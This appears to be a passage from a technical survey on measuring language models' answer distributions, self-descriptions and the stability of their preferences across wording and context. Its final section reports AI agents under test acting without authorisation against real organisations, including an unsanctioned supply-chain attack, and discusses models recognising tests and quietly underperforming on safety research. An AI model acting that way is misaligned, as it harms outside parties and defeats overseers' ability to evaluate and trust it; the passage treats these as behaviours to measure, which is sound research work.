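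Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore argues that the answer to the dispute depends on what the model can do before reinforcement learning. If it already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning can make them reliable. If it has all the necessary skills but never combines them, the outcome is less certain. Yuan and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a model trained on two functions separately could learn through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. But in Qu's tests on three small models, some that carried out each step reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After they were given a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

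Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, because the comparison requires access to the model from before the training. The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' conclusion as a description of most released open models, but it does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

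## Asking a model to describe its own answer distribution

Drawing and grouping samples takes time. A simpler method would be to ask the model for one reply that lists its main possible answers and how often it gives each. For the question about Australia's capital, an accurate reply would be that the model names Canberra about 70% of the time, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%.

A model's description of its answer distribution contains more information than a confidence number for one answer. "Canberra, 70%" doesn't show which answers make up the other 30%. If they are all Sydney, the entropy is 0.88 bits and the reader has one alternative to check. If they are spread evenly over 30 towns, the entropy is 2.35 bits and no single alternative stands out.

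A list of answers with percentages can also describe something other than the answer distribution, such as the model's confidence in each answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prompts a model to divide its confidence among all possible answers, with "None of the above" for the remainder. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write such lists. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On medical cases, a list of three diagnoses took 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one at a time. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

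The training rewards the model when each percentage matches the chance that the diagnosis is right. If the model would name tuberculosis in 95 of 100 separate runs, its list could be perfectly calibrated and still describe its answer distribution badly.

### Scoring a summary

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, developed a score for how well a text describes a model's answer distribution. They call a summary S ideal if it predicts the model's next answer B exactly as well as the sampled answers A₁ to A_N do:

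p(B | S) = p(B | A₁, …, A_N)

A summary of the model's answers fails if it names only Canberra, because it makes Sydney look too unlikely as the next answer. It also fails if it adds Perth, which the model never names.

Probabilities of whole answers are hard to compare, so Kirchhof and colleagues test one word at a time. They prove that, under mild conditions, matching predictions for every missing word are equivalent to the criterion above. The test works as follows:

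1. Draw 50 answers from the model for reference, then 50 fresh ones.
2. Remove one word from a fresh answer, leaving something like "The capital is ___".
3. Give a second model, the judge, the question and the summary, and record how probable it considers each possible missing word.
4. Repeat step 3 with the 50 reference answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
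6. Average the distances over all the removed words (skipping common ones such as "the"), all the fresh answers and 1,000 questions per question set.

The distance in step 5 is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the reference answers lead the judge to give Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. A summary that names only Canberra might lead it to give 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, a distance of 0.26. The summary "Probably Canberra, but possibly Sydney or Melbourne" might lead it to give 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.05.

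In the actual test, Kirchhof and colleagues first flatten the judge's probabilities with a temperature of 5, so that synonyms of the missing word get some weight. They work through an example in which a model answers seven times who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Four answers name Wilhelm Röntgen (the correct one), two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel. These are the scores of four summaries, multiplied by 1,000, with lower scores being better:

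| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly the others | 84 |
| The same, adding Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 78 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly the others | 92 |

Even the best summary's score is far from zero, partly because the summary leaves out details about Zeeman's work and partly because of noise. Scores are therefore useful only for comparing summaries of the same answers.

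To validate the score, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good and flawed summaries of 50 answers to each of 3,000 questions. When the flawed summary contained false facts, the score ranked the good one higher 98.8% of the time. A language model that simply rated each summary did almost as well, at 98.3%. A harder test compared good summaries with almost-good ones, which contained no errors but left out some possibilities and details. The score ranked the good summary higher 93.2% of the time, while the rating model did so 47.3% of the time, no better than chance.

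People's judgments also support the score. On 200 questions, its agreement with the majority of five raters was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.72 between individual raters. The rating model reached 0.52, but it did better than the new score on individual multiple-choice questions, so the new score's advantage doesn't hold for every kind of summary.

### Direct descriptions and summaries of samples

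Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models, including four reasoning models, on three sets of factual questions. They compared direct requests for a summary with a two-stage method, in which the model first answers the question several times and then summarises those answers. The baseline was the greedy answer alone. Lower scores are again better:

| Model | Greedy answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of ten samples |
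|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | – | 96 | 86 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | – | 108 | 91 |

Most models' descriptions of their own answer distributions scored worse than their greedy answers, and none scored more than slightly better. Summarising ten samples improved the score for every model except the two smallest. People who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions, so this two-stage method probably scores close to the best possible.

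The greedy answer is a strong baseline because models often give the same answer every time. Gemma 3 27B did so on 71% of the questions, and for those a single answer is the right summary. Direct summaries often add alternatives that the model wouldn't give. Qwen2.5 72B's summary after reasoning listed several possibilities 67% of the time when its samples all agreed, compared with 85% when they disagreed. The summaries therefore contain only a little information about how varied the answers are.

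An inaccurate description can still help someone who wants the right answer. On one question set, the true answer appeared in 71% of Qwen2.5 72B's greedy answers, 74% of its summaries after reasoning, and 76% of its summaries of samples. Summarising ten samples saves reading time more than computing time. It took a little over twice as long as writing one answer, because the model still has to generate the samples.

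Reasoning may help more when a model only has to state a single confidence number. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Its stated confidence was much more reliable when it had to reason at length before answering. Podolak and Verma suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore its answer distribution. If so, that exploration did not produce an accurate list of alternatives in the tests by Kirchhof and colleagues.

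Kirchhof and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries made from samples. Its summaries improved on the training questions but not on new ones, even when these came from the same question set, so it had probably memorised particular summaries. This was one fairly small model, and larger models might learn the task better. None of the 20 models was among the leading commercial models of 2026.

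### Drawing answers at stated frequencies

The reverse task is to give a model a distribution and ask it to draw samples from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when GPT-4o was asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 runs. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 70% and 30%. Over five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 for the samples and 0.03 for the descriptions.

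Step-by-step reasoning reduced the distance for samples only to 0.43. A model could use a procedure to turn a random number into an answer, but it would first need that number. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of runs.

The accurate descriptions are less impressive than they look because the prompt already contained the percentages. In other tests, the model has to supply the percentages itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the probabilities a model wrote for travel destinations with 300 single choices. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.64 at temperature 0.2 and still 0.61 at temperature 1. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that, on survey questions, the answer the model gave the highest percentage differed from its most probable answer 37% of the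 time.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to follow the distribution in a prompt. They used reinforcement learning that makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for its group of samples. No single answer is right or wrong here, since both A and B are valid draws. Giving the whole group one score doesn't work either, because every answer then has the average reward and the model learns nothing. Their solution rewards each answer according to how rare it is among the others:

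reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other samples)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and ten samples contain nine A's and one B. Each A matches eight of the nine other samples, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.89) = −0.38. The B matches none of the others, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. The average reward is −0.28. The B's reward is well above average and each A's is slightly below, so training makes B more probable.

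Training can't reinforce an answer that is missing from the group. If all ten samples are A, each gets a reward of −0.6, which is also the group average, so training doesn't make B more probable.

They tested the trained model on 100 targets from five families of distributions that were not used in training. The error below is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. The last two columns are checks on whether training damaged the model's general abilities.

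| Method | Median error | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Instruction-following test (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58% | 51% |
| Training directly on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48% | 28% |
| Training with the new reward | 0.376 | 58% | 53% |

Training with the new reward removed 36% of the error on unfamiliar families, 67% on familiar families with new settings, and 79% on the training targets. (The last two figures exclude the Zipf family.) Some large errors remained. When the prompt specified a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 68%. Training lowered this to 4%, which is still eight times the correct value.

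In a separate experiment on opinion questions and draws from an urn, training removed 56 to 69% of the error even when the prompt did not state the probabilities and the model had to infer them from context. This version of the training lowered the model's MMLU score by about two points.

These results show that much of the gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it lies in the model's own probabilities, so better sampling software can't remove it, but training can reduce it. The untrained model could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were about as wrong as its samples, so the results don't show that it fully understood the distributions. The target distribution also came from the prompt, so learning to follow it doesn't teach a model to report what it would answer when no target is given.

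### Training models to predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on a narrower kind of self-description. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character. They checked the prediction by running the prompt separately. GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 33% to 49% after training on 30,000 examples.

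Training also improved the models' predictions of how often their answers would have a given property. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70%. Binder and colleagues compared such predictions with 20 samples per prompt. In a task about animal names, training reduced Llama 3.1 70B's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, even though the training examples contained only temperature-0 answers and so gave no direct information about frequencies. Llama improved less on other properties.

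One explanation is that the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that another model couldn't learn from the same examples. Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. Later evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found a similar advantage when models explained their internal workings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none when two 8-billion-parameter models predicted how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Without privileged access, a model's self-description can still be useful, but another model trained on the same samples could describe the distribution just as well.

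Successful self-prediction has mostly involved short answers. Binder and colleagues' models failed to beat simple guessing when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a response. The adapter that Nakkiran and colleagues trained to predict a model's answers also tended to do worse when the model reasoned first. A model may be able to work out a one-word answer internally while predicting it, but not an answer that depends on hundreds of earlier tokens. This doesn't fully explain why Kirchhof and colleagues' training failed, since many of their questions had short answers. But their task was also harder because the model had to write out several alternatives and their likelihoods instead of predicting one property.

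Describing behaviour across many prompts seems harder still. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but the same models' predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their measured rates just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

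Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may compute its answer to one prompt, but never computes in any single step how often it behaves a certain way across many prompts. When they trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the training data. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training. Testing a trained model's self-description therefore requires samples drawn after the training.

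## Testing whether a tendency is stable

Garcia-Lorite and Merino found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preferred *The Dark Side of the Moon* when asked to name a single album, even at a temperature of 2.0. The preference did not hold when they let the model answer freely. It then wrote ranked lists in which *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* ranked highest overall and *The Dark Side of the Moon* was usually third or fourth.

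A disposition has to persist across samples, wordings and settings. Nobody can test every wording and setting, so a claim about a disposition should specify the behaviour, the range of conditions and how much the rate may vary within them. For example, "the model advises people to report expense fraud" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that the model gives this advice in at least 80% of samples, under any ordinary wording, in work emails, private chats and newspaper columns.

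A disposition can also be conditional. A model that gives the advice in work emails but never in private chats may have a dependable disposition to give it in work emails, even though it has no general one.

### Splitting the variance

Testing such a claim takes several contexts, several wordings in each context and several samples of each wording. Five contexts with ten wordings each and 20 samples per wording make 1,000 answers. Let p_cw be the share of "yes" answers for wording w in context c, let p_c be the average for that context, and let p be the overall average. With equal numbers throughout, the variance of a single yes-or-no answer is

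p(1 − p) = average of p_cw(1 − p_cw) + average of (p_cw − p_c)² + average of (p_c − p)²

The terms on the right are the variance due to sampling, wording and context. Here are three models that all answer yes half the time:

| Behaviour | Sampling | Wording | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes half the time under every wording | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes under half the wordings in each context, always no under the others | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
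| Always yes in half the contexts, always no in the others | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model in the top row is the hardest to predict in a single run, but its answer distribution is the most stable because nothing in the prompt changes it. The model in the middle row always gives the same answer to one wording, so running a single prompt repeatedly would make it look perfectly consistent.

In most models, the variance will come from a mixture of sampling, wording and context. Suppose the "yes" rates are 0.9 and 0.7 for two wordings in work emails, and 0.5 and 0.3 for two wordings in private chats. The total variance is 0.24, of which 0.19 comes from sampling, 0.01 from wording and 0.04 from context. Sampling accounts for about four fifths of the variance, even though the average rate falls from 0.8 in emails to 0.4 in chats. Single yes-or-no answers are noisy unless the rates are close to 0 or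 1, so researchers should report the rates alongside the breakdown of the variance.

Small samples can make wording seem to matter when it doesn't. With ten samples per wording, the measured rates of the model in the top row would have a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025, even though the true rates are identical. Subtracting the average of p_cw(1 − p_cw)/(n − 1) from the measured variance removes this noise on average, where p_cw is a measured rate and n is the number of samples per wording.

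Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used a similar split to study political opinions. They gave four open models 239 policy statements and drew 30 answers to each at temperature 0.8, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then repeated this with rewritten statements. One kind of rewrite changes only the emphasis, in the way that "voters want lower taxes" can become "it is lower taxes that voters want". For that rewrite, the variances were:

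| Model | Sampling | Wording | Topic | Wording's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 2.29 | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 1.29 | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 25% |

The typical difference in scale points is the square root of twice the variance. The rewrite moved Gemma-3-4B's answers by about 1.2 points and Qwen3-14B's by 0.6. The larger models' answers moved less, but they also varied less between topics, so wording accounted for about the same share of the variance. With passive sentences, however, that share fell with model size, from 21% to 12% for Gemma and from 18% to 12% for Qwen.

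The study also included negated statements, to which a model with a stable opinion should give a different answer. A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation has only a stable habit of agreeing. Under the kind of rewrite that caused the most failures, 27% of Gemma-3-4B's clear positions broke the expected pattern. Rewrites that reversed the meaning caused more of these failures than those that preserved it.

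### Measuring the distance between two distributions

When a question has more than two possible answers, a single rate can't describe how the distribution changed, so researchers compare the whole distributions. They often use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's probability. In the album test, the plain prompt gave *The Dark Side of the Moon* 0.90 and *Abbey Road* 0.10, and adding that the user was American changed these to 0.36 and 0.64. The distance is ½ × (0.54 + 0.54) = 0.54.

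The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions, p and q, with their midpoint m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here the midpoint is 0.63 and 0.37, the two sums are 0.274 and 0.215, and the divergence is 0.245 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 to 1, like the total variation distance.

Both numbers measure how well one answer distinguishes the two prompts. If someone picked one of the prompts by tossing a coin and showed you one answer to it, your best guess about which prompt they used would be right (1 + 0.54)/2 = 77% of the time. On average, the answer would give you 0.245 bits of information about which prompt it was.

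The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives more weight than the total variation distance to answers that appear or disappear. At temperature 0.8, adding that the user was Spanish lowered the top album's share from 0.90 to 0.80, while adding that the user was female raised it to 1. The total variation distance from the plain prompt is 0.10 for both users. The divergence is 0.014 for the Spanish user but 0.052 for the female user, because *Abbey Road* no longer appeared in the answers for the female user.

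Neither measure considers the order of the answers. On a seven-point scale, moving probability from 4 to 5 counts as much as moving it from 4 to 7. The Wasserstein distance, which Huang, Padó and Weeber also use, multiplies the probability moved by the distance it moves.

### Checking whether chance explains the difference

Two sets of answers drawn from the same distribution will usually differ a little. A *permutation test* measures how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one:

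1. Pool both sets of answers, for example 50 from each prompt.
2. Shuffle the pool and divide it into two new sets of 50.
3. Calculate the distance between the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Calculate the p-value, (1 + number of shuffles with at least the observed distance) / (1 + number of shuffles).

For the American user, a shuffle would almost never give a distance of 0.54, so the p-value would be about 0.0001. It would be about 0.06 for the female user and about 0.26 for the Spanish user, whose result could easily be due to sampling chance.

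Garcia-Lorite and Merino described their results using a simpler rule, counting a change in the top album's share if it exceeded 0.06, or three runs out of 50. If the true share were 0.9, two sets of 50 answers to the same prompt would differ by more than that about a quarter of the time. Their results for the user's age are more convincing because the same pattern appeared at all three temperatures, which is unlikely to happen by chance. As the stated age rose, *Abbey Road* gained on *The Dark Side of the Moon* and overtook it between the ages of 60 and 70.

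Testing many prompts creates false alarms. Even if no prompt has any effect, twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but detecting a real effect then takes more samples.

A *bootstrap* estimates the precision of the measured distance. The researcher repeatedly draws 50 answers with replacement from each observed set and recalculates the distance. For the American user, the middle 95% of the results would run from roughly 0.38 to 0.70, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. Bootstrapped distances also tend to be somewhat too large, because noise usually makes two similar distributions look more different.

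### A loan classification with a known answer

Garcia-Lorite and Merino apply these measures to a task, then to variations of it. Their Monte Carlo framework is named after the technique of estimating something by random sampling. In one case that has a right answer, they described a borrower who earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt included the classification rules, under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. This borrower pays 40%, so the right answer is medium.

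They worded the question five ways and ran each version 100 times at each temperature. The wording strongly affected how often the model was wrong, and every time it was wrong, it classified the risk as high. Asking the model to review the ratio didn't solve the problem, and some alternative wordings made it worse.

One version of the prompt asked for the classification first and an explanation on the next line. Some replies began with high risk, worked out the ratio and then changed the classification to medium. Those replies are wrong if only the first classification counts, but every reply to that version was right if the whole reply counts. The rule for grouping replies can therefore cause part of what looks like an effect of wording.

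The framework also assigns a loss to each answer. The expected loss is the sum of each answer's probability multiplied by its loss. If a false high-risk rating costs a bank €500 and occurs in 20% of runs, the expected loss is €100 per borrower. A safeguard that reduces the rate to 5% lowers the expected loss to €25. The distance between the distributions before and after the safeguard would show that the answers changed, but not whether the safeguard helped.

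How a safeguard is given to the model can matter as much as its content. In the album test, Garcia-Lorite and Merino first sent a message saying that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, then asked the question separately. At temperature 2.0, the album was still 2 of the 50 answers (4%). When they put both sentences in one prompt, it didn't appear in any of 300 runs, so its true rate was probably below 1%.

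### Testing long answers

Shares are hard to calculate when answers are long and no two say quite the same thing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test that needs no groups:

1. Draw the same number of answers to the original prompt and to a changed one.
2. Convert every answer to an embedding.
3. Collect the cosine similarities between pairs of original answers, which reflect ordinary variation.
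4. Collect the similarities between each original answer and each answer to the changed prompt.
5. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections.
6. Shuffle the answers between the prompts many times, repeating steps 3 to 5, to get a p-value.

The shuffling has to move whole answers and not individual similarities, because one unusual answer affects every pair it belongs to.

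Rauba and colleagues used this test to see how nine models' answers to a medical question changed when they told the models to act in one of eight roles. Four roles were medical, such as doctor and nurse. The others were a comedian, a robot from the future, a reviewer for an AI conference and a child. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect, but the other roles did in five of eight tests. They conclude that smaller models are less robust.

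The results for individual models are more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B behaved like the large models, with no significant change for medical roles and changes for three of the other four. Gemma-2-9B changed for three medical roles and none of the others. Two small models showed no significant change, possibly because their answers varied too much for the test to detect one. Of the 72 tests, 18 were significant, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

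A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that two distributions are the same. The test detects only differences that affect the similarity scores, and Hoche and colleagues found that a general encoder can rate contradictory sentences as very similar. The test could therefore miss a change from one drug to another in a long medical answer.

Stability is desirable only when the change to the prompt is irrelevant. Rauba and colleagues therefore also compared changes that should not affect a recommendation about heart disease, such as the patient's name, with changes that should, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group. A good model changes its answers only in the second case. Phi-3 detected more of the relevant changes than any other model when the allowed false-alarm rate was 1%, but Mistral-7B detected the most when it was 5%.

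### Evidence for stable preferences

The best-known case for stable values in language models comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), whose work Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, summarise and then challenge. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a noise level σ:

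P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's utility is one unit higher than B's and both noise levels are 0.5, a model should choose A about 92% of the time. The formula allows some inconsistency between samples, but it can't fit a model that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The utilities fitted the choices well, and the fit was better for larger models. The preferences also held when the questions were translated into seven languages, reworded, given different option labels, or placed after unrelated text. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another.

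In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They ran 12 models ten times per case at temperature 1. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The prompt demanded a choice, but that doesn't fully explain the consistency, since about 99% of responses still recommended one option after they removed the demand.

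To test the effect of wording, they also rewrote the sentences that described the ethical conflict. They tested three models with five degrees of rewording, from 20% to 100% of the words. At every degree, fewer than 9% of choices changed on average, compared with 3% when they reran the original text. When they reversed the ethical content, 23% changed.

These results show that the choices depend more on content than on phrasing. But the 23% figure could mean either that the models had other good reasons for the choices they kept or that they were not very sensitive to the values involved.

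From the choices, Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gives to four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. If p is the chance of choosing the first option, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w_v × d_v

where w_v is the weight of value v, and d_v is how much better the first option serves it. Suppose the first option is one point better at avoiding harm and one point worse for autonomy. A model with weights of 1 for avoiding harm and 0.5 for autonomy would choose it 62% of the time.

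The weights are less certain than the choices. When other doctors labelled which values each option served, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order for only two. The paraphrase test measured choices, so it is stronger evidence for stable decisions than for any particular ranking of a model's values.

### Evidence that preferences depend on context

Trhlik and colleagues argue that earlier tests of stability changed only incidental features of the prompt. In their own test, they varied the task instead. Each model made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or while simply answering the question. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

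In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. The rankings differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues then tested Llama-3.3-70B with other kinds of change:

| Change | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 tests (5%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 tests (10%) |
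| Context | 22 of 60 tests (37%) |

Chance alone would produce a 5% rate, so temperature had no clear effect, but chance can't explain the 37% rate for context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least, with 15.

A repeat of the utility experiment used 50 outcomes. The overall order hardly depended on context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical orders. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Both can be true because the list mixed outcomes as different as a nuclear war and a gift of one dollar. A model can always rank the war last and still reorder outcomes with similar utilities.

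Some of the reordering affected questions relevant to safety. In six of seven world regions, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one human death when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. The same was true in two regions for the video script and in none for the other three contexts.

Exchange rates varied too. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of this gap may be noise, because five estimates of the same rate would differ even if the rate had not changed. Ratios also become unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility close to zero.

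The larger difficulty is interpreting the model's choices, because a model writing a Reddit post may choose what would suit Reddit, as a speechwriter chooses arguments for a client. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. This distinction may not matter to someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour, but it is crucial to someone who wants to know whether the model has values of its own.

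Answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji went with a tweet, running each question five times at temperature 0.2. The five answers were not all the same on over half of the questions, although both models were highly consistent on mathematics. A model can vary this often and still strongly favor one emoji. If the most common emoji had a probability of 0.87 on every question, all five runs would give that emoji only about half the time, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.50.

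Variation between runs also doesn't rule out a stable tendency, since the distribution of answers may stay the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have stable values. They gave value surveys to 106 models, querying each model 150,000 times, and found that each advanced model's answers clustered fairly tightly.

Descriptions of social or economic pressure moved that centre most for power, stimulation and pleasure, and hardly at all for concern for others. Reasoning before answering made the models 10 to 14% less sensitive to most kinds of pressure but 13% more sensitive to descriptions of risk. A value's stability can therefore depend on the kind of change being tested.

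### Why the studies reach different conclusions

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) compared the influence of the model with that of its instructions. Models judged one another's replies against a written list of values, such as kindness. The judges weren't told which model had written a reply, and the models weren't shown the criteria when writing their replies. A model's score determined how much its judgements counted.

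Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate assistant. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. They take the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

The percentages depend on the choice of personas. If the personas' scores had been half as far apart, their variance would have been a quarter as large, and their share would have fallen from 79% to about 48%. The two percentages also add up to 100%, leaving no separate share for interactions between model and persona. A test of persistence should above all measure these interactions, in which one model is, for example, kinder than another as a Taoist but less kind as a corporate assistant.

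Changing the questions also changed some of the rankings. Among five models without personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kindness score on all three sets of questions, but Grok 4 ranked fourth on questions from Reddit and second on questions people had written for AI assistants.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they changed different things:

| Study | What changed | Result |
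|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Nothing; wording; ethical content | 3%; under 9%; 23% of choices flipped |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Temperature; wording; writing task | 5%; 10%; 37% of tests significant |
| Huang, Padó and Weeber | Nothing; wording; topic | Variance of 0.09; 0.76; 2.29 for Gemma-3-4B |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Over half of emoji questions got mixed answers |
| Chang and colleagues | Persona; model | 79%; 21% of variance |

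The numbers in different rows are not comparable, because a flipped choice, a significant test and a share of variance measure different things. Statistical significance also reflects the number of samples more than the size of an effect. In each of the top three rows, however, repeating the prompt or changing the temperature had the smallest effect, rewording had a larger one, and changing the content or the task had the largest.

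Mazeika and colleagues could therefore be right that a model's preferences stay the same when a question is reworded, and Trhlik and colleagues could also be right that they shift with the task. The evidence supports treating broad priorities as stable, such as preferring a saved life to a small payment, but not a precise exchange rate between outcomes or the order of two closely ranked ones.

A better test would vary contexts, wordings and samples together, on the same questions and with one measure. Trhlik and colleagues come closest, since they tested paraphrases within each context, but only for one model.

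### Applying the method to harmful behaviour

A single harmful act by a model is also only one sample. In July 2026, AI agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the cybersecurity test gave them open internet access and had some safety filters switched off. The incident proves that the behaviour is possible under those conditions, but it doesn't show whether it would happen in half of such runs or one in 10,000.

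In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through code that other software depends on).

To test an explanation of such an incident, researchers can replay the scenario many times with one detail changed. Suppose they suspect that the model attacked because it treated its target as fictional. They could run 100 replays with the original prompt and 100 with an added statement that the target is real, then compare the attack rates. A sharp fall in the rate would support the explanation, and no change would count against it, although the model might have treated the target as fictional despite the statement.

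Asking the model whether such an attack would be harmful is no substitute for replays, because a model's answers about an action and its behaviour when it can take that action are different distributions.

If a newer model attacked less often than an older one but also recognised tests more often, the lower rate could reflect a better disposition or better recognition of tests. Replays that look like tests can't separate these explanations, because the newer model might behave differently when it sees no sign of a test.

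Researchers can also change only how they describe a task. A developer who wants to know whether a model quietly does worse work on safety research could give it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. The model might, for example, complete 10% of the graded items when they are described as safety research and 16% when they are described as capability research.

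One poor piece of work wouldn't reveal such a gap, because it would look like an ordinary failure on a hard task. Matching the tasks keeps the difficulty the same, so a consistent gap suggests that the framing causes it. If the graded items were independent, about 490 items under each framing would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Comparing matched tasks directly can reduce that number, but more items may be needed if those from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

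Two descriptions of a task are enough to show that how the task is described can change the quality of the model's work. To find out whether the model responds to safety research in general or only to certain kinds, researchers need to test several descriptions of each kind and run each one repeatedly.

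## Judging variety where answers should differ

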